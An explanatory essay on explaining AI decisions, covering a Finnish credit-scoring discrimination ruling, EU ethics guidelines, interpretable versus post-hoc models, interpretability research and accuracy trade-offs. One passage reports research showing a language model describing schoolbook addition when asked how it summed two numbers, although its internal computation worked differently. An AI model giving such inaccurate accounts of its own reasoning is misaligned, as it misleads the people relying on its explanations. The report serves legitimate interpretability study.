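# Explaining AI decisions to different audiences: accuracy, black boxes and the limits of after-the-fact explanation

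## What does it mean to explain an AI decision, and when is a system called a black box?

Explaining an AI decision means telling people how a computer system arrived at a particular output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or an estimate of the risk that a prisoner will offend again. Most of these systems use a model, a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Engineers usually fit the function to records of past cases instead of writing it by hand, and the result may be a one-line formula or a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Research on making these predictions understandable is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, and dates back at least to the early 1990s. Lawyers and regulators work on it alongside computer scientists, because organisations use models to make decisions about people, who may want to object.

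### One refusal, several questions

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to justify its decision, then that it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes how the score was produced.

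When the man asked "why?", he could have meant several things. He might have wanted to know which data the company used. It had checked its own records and a register of payment defaults and found nothing against him, so it based the score on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. Nobody had looked at his income. Or he might have wanted to know how the system combined those facts. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group he belonged to, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

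A refused customer may also want to know what would have changed the result. In this case, the applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. That is useless as advice because he could hardly act on it, but it is very strong evidence of discrimination. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal remarked on it when considering the last question he might ask, whether the decision was justified. The tribunal held that it was not, found multiple discrimination, and prohibited the practice, backing the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected that no outside body should define a lender's credit criteria, but the company did not appeal.

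The Alan Turing Institute's guidance on AI ethics makes the same distinction between knowing how and why a model behaved as it did and being able to justify the process and its outcome. A complete account of the Finnish points system would have explained all the arithmetic, but not whether the process or its outcome was justified. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* adds that an explanation may cover why similar-looking circumstances led to different outcomes. Two neighbours of the same age and sex, one of whom grew up speaking Swedish, could have asked Svea Ekonomi that question.

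On the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Ombudsman describes the ruling as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting and says the method itself is not unusual. Finland's financial supervisor, the FIN-FSA, reported in *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some credit institutions had still not assessed whether their scoring criteria comply with equality law.

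### The 2019 guidelines

A year after the ruling, on 8 April 2019, the European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the most influential European statement of what people should be able to expect in such cases. The guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, and explainability is part of the one on transparency. It rests on a broader principle that the group called explicability: processes should be transparent, a system's capabilities and purpose should be openly communicated, and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group argued that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

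The group said that when a system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a timely explanation suited to the expertise of the person asking, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. It also said that developers might have to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to explain, or the reverse, and that explaining why a model produced a particular output is not always possible. It called such cases "black box" algorithms and asked for other measures to make up for the missing explanation, including records that let an auditor retrace what happened.

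These claims are in tension. An organisation could answer a request for an explanation by saying that explaining would reduce accuracy, or that the output cannot be explained at all. The more often those replies are true, the less the demand for explanations achieves. The group did put some limit on the first reply. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that commenters on the December 2018 draft asked what to do when principles conflict. The experts added a section on trade-offs, where they wrote that a system should not go ahead in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

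The guidelines are not legally binding, because the Commission asked for non-binding guidance and, as Smuha points out, its expert groups have no power to make legal rules. All 52 members, including academics, industry representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates, signed the text. That gives it some weight as a statement of common ground, although according to its first page not every member agreed with every sentence.

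EU legislators later referred to the guidelines in the preamble to the AI Act, the Union's binding law on AI. The preamble's numbered recitals give reasons for the law but create no duties of their own. *Recital 27* describes the guidelines as "seven non-binding ethical principles" that should be applied "when possible" in designing models and should in any case serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. It summarizes transparency as "appropriate traceability and explainability", together with informing people of their rights, but mentions neither the trade-off with accuracy nor the exception for black boxes. According to *Recital 7*, the Act's common rules for high-risk systems should also take the guidelines into account.

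### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Explainability has no precise definition in law or ethics, according to *Explaining the black box* (2020). In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that interpretability can have an all-purpose definition either, because what helps a person follow a calculation about credit records does not help with the pixels of a photograph. Still, most of the argument depends on the distinction between a model that people can follow and an explanation added to a model they cannot.

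Rudin describes an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form, for instance by allowing it only a few variables or by requiring it to add up separate contributions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a formula that estimates a house's price as 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postal code. For a home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postal code score of 2, the estimate is 100,000 + 4,000 + 30,000 + 60,000, or 194,000. An interpretable model can still be a bad one, but its faults are visible. In this case, anyone can redo the sum and see that 50 for a square metre is implausibly little next to 10,000 for a room.

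A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output afterwards, without changing the model. The EDPS gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays but is too complex for a radiologist to follow. A separate program can alter parts of the image, record how the prediction changes, and produce a heat map of the regions that most affected it. The EDPS uses "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" to mean accounts of its decisions, which may include post-hoc ones. Rudin argues that many post-hoc explanations only describe trends in a model's predictions, and that "summaries of predictions" would be a less misleading name for them.

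Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Rudin imagines a lender whose model refuses a loan on any of these grounds: a short credit history together with at least one bad past trade; at least four bad past trades; or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The full list is a global explanation, because it shows how the model treats every applicant. A customer refused on the third ground needs to see only that ground, which is a local explanation. Her explanation would be just as short if the full list had hundreds of grounds.

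This local explanation answers only some of the questions the Finnish applicant might have asked. The customer learns a sufficient reason for the refusal, but not what would have got her the loan, because a second ground for refusal may also apply to her. In that case, clearing up the delinquency would not change the decision. An approval is harder to explain than a refusal under the same model, since the lender would have to show that none of the grounds for refusal applied.

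Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be unfaithful, as another of Rudin's examples shows. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history to forecast whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the American data she has worked with, so an analyst who builds a simpler model to imitate the first might end up with a rule by which a person is "predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule could reproduce the forecasts fairly accurately, but a defendant or judge who relied on it would be wrong about what the model had done, because race was never an input. The model may still be unfair to black defendants, but showing that would take a different argument, about the effects of using criminal history.

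### How the model works and how the world works

A faithful explanation of a model describes only the model. In the earlier house-price formula, an owner who turns one room into two by putting up a partition wall raises the estimate by 10,000. That is how the calculation works, but we can't tell from the formula whether a buyer in the housing market would pay 10,000 more for the same floor area with an extra wall. Rudin makes the same point about models that forecast reoffending. They are purely predictive, and a variable's importance in the model does not show that it causes the outcome.

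Statements about a model and statements about the world are easy to confuse because both use the word "because". The Finnish applicant lost points because his mother tongue was Finnish, but this does not mean that speaking Finnish makes anyone worse at paying bills. A person who wants to challenge a decision may need only the statement about the model. But someone who wants to know how to become creditworthy, or a doctor who wants to know what is making a patient ill, is asking about the world, and a correct description of a model could badly mislead them.

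### Too complicated, or kept secret

A black box is a system that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Rudin gives two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. Some systems are black boxes for both reasons.

Svea Ekonomi is also a clear case of secrecy. After the company refused him credit, another customer, a Mr Linden, asked it for his data and an explanation. According to the compliance website GDPR Register, the company answered that its automated decision process was a trade secret. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman examined the process and found, among other things, a categorical upper age limit. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish notice republished by the European Data Protection Board, records that the company had to tell the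 complainant what logic it used, what part this played in the decision and what it meant for him. Because an age limit can be stated in one line, explaining it required only an order to disclose and no computer science research.

Complexity has no such cure, and no sharp threshold either. 

AI4Europe's *A Simple Guide to Explainable AI* counts a small decision tree, which sorts cases by one question after another, as a transparent box because the path a case takes through the tree explains the decision. The guide counts a large enough tree as a black box, although it uses the same kind of logic. The larger tree is opaque because a reader can't keep track of all of it. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and a deep neural network exceeds that by many orders of magnitude, even when its owner publishes every number in it.

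Outsiders know which variables go into a complicated but public model and what form its function has, and they can study its parts. They may not even be able to run test cases on a simple but secret one. Rudin suspects that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secret but not complicated. She adds that the owner of a secret model has a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires, because rivals can easily reconstruct a model with few variables.

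The EU expert group used "black box" to mean cases in which an explanation is not possible. On that reading, the exception covers models too complex to explain, but not a lender who could explain an age limit and prefers not to. Complexity also prevents the organisation using a model from understanding it, which the EDPS treats as a separate problem. A deployer that does not know how its system reaches decisions has little to disclose, and the EDPS regards an institution's understanding of its own system as a prerequisite for giving the people affected the information it owes them.

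### What makes a decision high-stakes

The expert group says that how much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output are. It contrasts inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that evaluates whether a convicted offender should get parole, where an error can keep someone in prison. Rudin similarly uses "high-stakes" for predictions that deeply affect human lives, and her main examples are health care and criminal justice.

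Credit falls between the extremes. A man who cannot buy building materials on credit may be able to pay cash, while a family that cannot get a mortgage may have no alternative. His case also shows a weakness in measuring stakes by the harm an error would cause. The scoring service may have been right that men default more often than women, and the score may have come out as its designers intended. The tribunal condemned the use of such statistics in place of any look at the man's own finances. The group's other criterion, a significant impact on people's lives, fits his complaint better because it applies whether or not the output was accurate.

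## Why can some outputs not be fully explained?

The EU expert group wrote that explaining an output is not always possible, but did not say why. Three years earlier, Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society at Berkeley, had given three possible reasons in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). Companies and governments may keep a system secret on purpose. Most people cannot read code, so they cannot understand a program even when it is published. And some models are opaque even to a trained engineer with full access, because they optimise over a great many dimensions at once and people do not reason that way.

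Disclosure removes opacity caused by secrecy, as it did with Svea Ekonomi's age limit, and an expert can read code for people who can't. Burrell's remaining kind of opacity is harder to remove. It has several causes, and one can affect a model without the others.

### Joint effects, nameless quantities and size

People usually explain a decision by listing factors and saying how much each one counted. This works for a formula that adds up separate contributions, such as the one for house prices, but fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a lender's model refuses people who have recently moved house or changed jobs, but approves those who have done both, because people who relocate for work tend to repay. An applicant who moved but kept her job is refused. She would have got the loan if she had not moved, or if she had also changed jobs. Moving counts against some applicants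 and in favour of others, so no fixed number of points can represent its effect.

When a model uses only two factors, we can describe how they combine. But Rudin reports that calculating a COMPAS score requires more than 130 factors. Even 130 factors form 8,385 pairs and 357,760 triples, and a model that can use all of them can contain more interactions than anyone could list. This is one reason Rudin favours models with few factors, where a reader can see how they act together.

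The quantities inside a model may also have no everyday name. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers from earlier in the network, adjusts the total by a simple rule and passes it on. Training chooses weights that make the final output accurate, but it doesn't require the numbers in between to correspond to human concepts. Burrell examined a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two closed loops, but the network did not break the task into loops, bars or strokes.

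People can sometimes learn a concept they have no word for. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around concepts taken from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the players got better at the puzzles and that their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, though it is hard to tell how completely. They learned from the positions, without a verbal explanation. That may be enough for grandmasters, but a lender can hardly explain a refusal to a customer this way.

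Size is an obstacle to explaining a model's output even when every part of the model is readable. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token by keeping only the most strongly active ones and switching off the rest. The test looked for the smallest number that raised the prediction error by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At one second per neuron, a reader would need more than 79 hours to go through the 286,000 neurons for a single token.

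### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes on the grounds that any explanation of one must be wrong somewhere. By an explanation she means a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. If it matched the original completely, she argues, nobody would need the original, and the original would have been interpretable to begin with. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell whether their explanation is correct cannot trust it.

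Her argument is a good one against explanations as she defines them, which are meant to stand in for the whole model, but it does not work against statements that cover less. The one reason her imagined lender gives a refused customer is exact, although it leaves out the rest of the list. Engineers can also build a network whose score never falls when income rises and nothing else changes. That fact holds for every applicant and is worth knowing, but nobody could reconstruct the network from it.

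Matching a model's outputs is also different from matching its calculation. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, and they agree for every other upper limit too, but the formula is a poor description of what the first program does. If somebody found a short formula that agreed with a black box in every case, Rudin's practical advice to use the formula and drop the black box would still be right, but this would not mean that the black box had been interpretable.

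Her 90% figure also needs a qualification. An analyst can run both models on a given applicant and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. This catches some of the errors but misses cases where the outputs match for different reasons, as with the misleading rule about race in her reoffending example.

One reply from the philosophy of science is that explanations can still be useful despite being false in places. Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) compares post-hoc explanations with idealised scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, but the law still explains why the pressure in a sealed tank rises by a tenth when the gas warms from 300 to 330 kelvin. Leaving out the molecular detail makes the effect of temperature easier to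 see.

Physicists can rely on the gas law because they know that it fails at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns liquid, and they have better equations to measure the error. Anyone who simplifies a black box also needs to know where the simplification goes wrong and whether that matters for the question at hand, and the explanation alone cannot tell them. The gas law can also be wrong about a particular molecule without causing a problem, provided the average comes out right. But a refused borrower wants to know about her own case, and a simplification that is right about most borrowers may be wrong about her.

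### Limits from mathematics

Rudin's argument does not apply to exact partial explanations, such as the single ground for refusal, but these can be hard to find. Computer scientists define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. For example, a lender might give applicants 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for meeting four conditions and approve anyone with at least 6. For an applicant who meets all four, the conditions worth 5 and 3 points are a smallest sufficient reason, which the lender can find by taking the largest contributions first. No such shortcut works for neural networks in general. To confirm by brute force that 10 out of 50 yes-or-no facts settle the output, the lender would have to try every combination of the other 40, about 1.1 trillion.

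Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues compared kinds of model on this basis in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Their main results look like this:

| Question about one decision | Points score | Decision tree | Neural network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
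| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |

"Easy" means that some method can solve the problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The theorems assume yes-or-no inputs and exact answers. They also concern the worst case, so a particular network may be quick to explain. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for yes-or-no functions in general, it is also hard to find a small set of facts that fixes the output with a given probability rather than with certainty.

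Testing the effect of one specific change takes little computation with any of these models. If a customer asks whether she would have got the loan without a particular late payment, the lender can edit her application and run it again. Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision takes more computation because it requires searching through all possible changes.

Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by averaging over combinations of them, raise a similar difficulty. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the reasons explanation software scales badly. The paper cites a proof by Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues that exact values are hard to compute for logistic regression and for networks whose neurons use an S-shaped curve, even when the inputs vary independently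 of one another. In practice, programs often estimate the values instead.

Logistic regression is a surprising entry on that list because it is one of the most readable models in use. It adds up points and converts the total into a probability. People can also follow small decision trees, but one row of the table lists decision trees as "hard". These theorems show that a particular kind of explanation can take a lot of computation even for a model that a person can read, so they do not sort models into transparent ones and black boxes.

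Another limit is the length of the description a rule needs. Suppose a model takes 30 yes-or-no facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. There are 2^30 possible applicants, about 1.07 billion, and a rule can give either answer for each, so there are 2^(2^30) possible rules. A text of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2^*k* rules, so nearly all of these rules need a description of almost 2^30 bits, or 134 megabytes. If the description may be wrong about one applicant in ten, the length needed is multiplied by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of a one-in-ten event, about 0.47. A typical rule then still takes about 71 megabytes.

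This calculation assumes a rule drawn at random from all possible rules, but trained models are not random in this way. For example, a points score over 30 facts fits on one line. No exact account of a whole model that a computer could follow can be shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can compute this length, so researchers who search a large network for a short exact account and fail have not shown that none exists.

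### Tracing circuits in a language model

Large language models are enormous, their many inputs interact, and their internal quantities have no names. They are now the main test of how much people can understand about a network by examining its internal workings. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

For years, interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong units to study, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model. They trained it to imitate part of the original network using units called features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

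Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a replacement model with 30 million features. For each prompt, they recorded which features were active and added error terms where the replacement differed from the original. They then traced how the features affected one another in a graph, kept the connections that mattered most for the output, and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

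In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real.

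Another prompt, closer to the decisions people want explained, described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses the graph, in which the listed symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and these lead to its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which would point to a disorder of the bile system.

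These are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also does not explain the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words.

A model's explanation of its own answer may not describe how it reached that answer. When presenting the research, Anthropic asked whether Claude's step-by-step reasoning gives the actual steps or is sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion already reached. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch in simple addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer,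 the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned to describe addition from explanations written by people, and had learned to do addition separately. A customer given the schoolbook account could not tell that it was wrong, especially since the sum is correct.

### The return to single neurons

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole mechanisms and towards problems where it could measure progress directly. OpenAI researchers instead trained models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, rather than the usual thousands, and found small, understandable circuits for simple behaviours.

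In 2026, several groups returned to studying the neurons of ordinary models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on one common type of learned feature. If this is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of an imperfect replacement for it.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to popularise the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, he says he now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence. For instance, a neuron that seemed to mix cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, as Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. From preliminary audits of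 the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the interpretable share at about 1.7%, though for a different model and with weaker tools. He warns that the new figure depends on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one thing.

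In November, his colleagues published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a single Qwen model and had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

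In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name John both in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would look incoherent if it were described by the texts that activate it, but it contributes the same thing each time. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with a tool called the J-lens. In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes its developers as saying that it accounts for "less than a tenth" of the activity inside Claude.

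Other specialists doubt that this changes much. Newsroom America quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and Chris Potts of Stanford, who calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

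Hilton's and Cammarata's figures conflict less than they appear to, because listing what each neuron does is different from explaining how thousands of them produced one word. The recent work makes progress on internal quantities that have no name, but much less on joint effects and size. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter, and inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size in all four families of standard models tested.

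### Not yet explained, or not explainable

"Nobody can explain this output" can mean that nobody can explain it yet or that nobody ever could. For most outputs of language models, only the first claim has good support. Anthropic achieved its success rate of one in four with the tools of early 2025, and estimates of how many neurons people can understand have changed greatly since 2023.

A claim that an output cannot be explained can be assessed only if it specifies how complete the explanation must be, how long it may be and who has to understand it. There is very probably no exact explanation of an entire large language model that a refused borrower could read in a few minutes, although nobody can prove this for a particular model. But any lender that can run its model can tell the borrower exactly whether one fewer late payment would have changed the result. An organisation that invokes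 the expert group's exception for black boxes should therefore have to say which question it cannot answer.

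## Does a more explainable model have to be less accurate?

The EU expert group also conceded that a system may have to lose some accuracy to become easier to explain. That loss would matter a great deal in medicine, where many patients would rather have a correct diagnosis than one that is easy to explain. Most comparisons have found that readable models lose little or no accuracy on tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as a bank's customer files), but the loss can be very large for photographs and language.

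### Where the belief comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the belief its best-known form in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where he wrote that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He had helped create CART, a 1984 program for building decision trees, and he graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. His newer method, the random forest, grows perhaps 100 trees with some random variation and combines their votes. He gave it A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, because nobody can trace a prediction through 100 trees. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the result afterwards.

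Breiman supported the grades with error rates on ten datasets. The forest beat a single tree on all of them, but by very different margins. Its error rate was 3.4% instead of 12.4% for letters of the alphabet, and 6.2% instead of 17.1% for handwritten digits. For diabetes, it was 24.2% instead of 25.3%. An image of a letter contains enough information to identify the letter, but two people with identical medical records may differ in whether they have diabetes, and no number of trees can predict that difference. The contrast is not perfect, since the forest also cut a high error rate on 214 samples of glass, from 30.4% to 22.0%.

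Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the simple models Breiman had in mind were weaker than they needed to be. Some were linear formulas, in which risk has to rise or fall steadily with age. The others were CART trees, which are built by picking one question at a time, without checking whether a less promising first question would have led to a better tree. Computers in 1984 could do little more than that.

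Rudin also notes that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made this point to Breiman in a comment on the paper when it came out. Hoadley reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data, and that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

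In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI and included a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin notes that the chart was drawn without any data and that its axes have no units. She adds that most researchers now learn deep learning rather than interpretable methods, so many never try to build the interpretable model that would test the belief that explainability reduces accuracy.

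### What a restriction can cost

The belief does have some mathematics behind it. Let F be a family of models and S a smaller family inside it, and let L(f) be the error rate of model f over all the cases it could ever meet. Then

min L(f) over S ≥ min L(f) over F,

because the best model in S is also in F. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a set of such families, each inside the next. Every points score is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Every linear model is an additive model, which can use a curve in place of each weight, so that risk might fall steeply up to the age of 40 and then level off. Moving to a wider family never makes the best available model worse, but it may not make it any better either. If risk really does rise in a straight line, the freedom to draw curves gains nothing.

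In practice, nobody gets to pick the best model in a family. Analysts choose on the basis of a limited sample, and a flexible family can fit accidents of the sample that will not recur. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard guarantee for a family of N models and n training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

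With 1,000 training cases and a probability of 95%, the added term is about 7 percentage points for a family of 1,000 models and about 34 points for a family of 10^100. With a million cases, these fall to 0.2 and 1.1 points. All four figures are upper limits, and large neural networks often do far better than such limits suggest. Still, the formula shows why a small family can be more accurate when data are scarce, and why that advantage shrinks as data accumulate.

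Rudin writes the balance between accuracy and size into the training itself. The program looks for the model that minimises

error rate on the training data + λ × size of the model,

where size might be the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the analyst would accept one more percentage point of training error to get rid of one rule. Suppose a list of three rules is wrong in 33% of cases, for a total of 0.36. A list of ten rules would have to be wrong in fewer than 26% of cases to beat it. The analyst has set a price for simplicity here, but may not end up paying it. If the seven extra rules only fit accidents of the sample, the shorter list will do just as well on new cases.

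### COMPAS and a list of three rules

CORELS, a program that Rudin helped develop, solves this problem for rule lists. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

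COMPAS, the commercial score that American courts use, needs more than 130 factors. A short list of rules needs only age, number of priors and, optionally, sex. Rudin reports that the two had similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases on the Broward County data.

The extra inputs also create opportunities for error, because somebody has to type them in. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A defendant can also check three facts about himself much more easily than 130. Not every mistake changes a score, but Rudin writes that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined the outcome of bail decisions.

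This is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin suspects that only secrecy makes it a black box. The comparison shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 inputs did not make it more accurate in Broward County, but it does not test a readable model against a powerful black box. Rudin cites other research that did, and it found that standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

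The list counts being male against an 18-year-old defendant, much as the Finnish credit score counted it against the applicant, but here the defendant's lawyer can see the rule and object to it.

### The asthma pattern

In the 1990s a group of American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and several colleagues, describes the project. The neural network Caruana trained was the most accurate model, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

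The pattern was real because doctors, knowing that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, gave these patients intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers could delete the asthma rule from a list of rules, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned, so they decided against using the network on patients.

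By 2015 Caruana's group had an additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs, that was about as accurate on the pneumonia records as the black-box models they compared it with. Doctors could see the asthma term and correct it. They could also see that the model assigned lower risk to some other serious conditions, a pattern nobody had looked for.

In this case, anyone who ranked models by test error alone would have preferred the dangerous version. The test records came from hospitals that were already giving asthmatic patients extra care, so a model that included the pattern scored better on them than one that left it out. Rudin gives a similar example from radiology, where a neural network for chest X-rays relied partly on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient's lungs. A model like that can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital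 buys a new machine.

A readable model can also raise accuracy by helping people repair the data. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out where the results made no sense. Correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple.

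### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

Rudin and her colleagues' theory of why readable models do so well starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. His example was a linear formula that uses any five of 30 variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Many of these formulas usually come within 1% of the best fit, but which variables appear to matter depends on the formula.

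Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a family F as

{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ },

where the errors are those on the available data and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. In an earlier paper, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr showed that a large Rashomon set can, under suitable assumptions, guarantee that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. Imagine every curve that could relate age to risk, arranged so that similar curves lie close together. If the good curves fill a large region, then somewhere near a wiggly one there is probably a smoother one that is also good.

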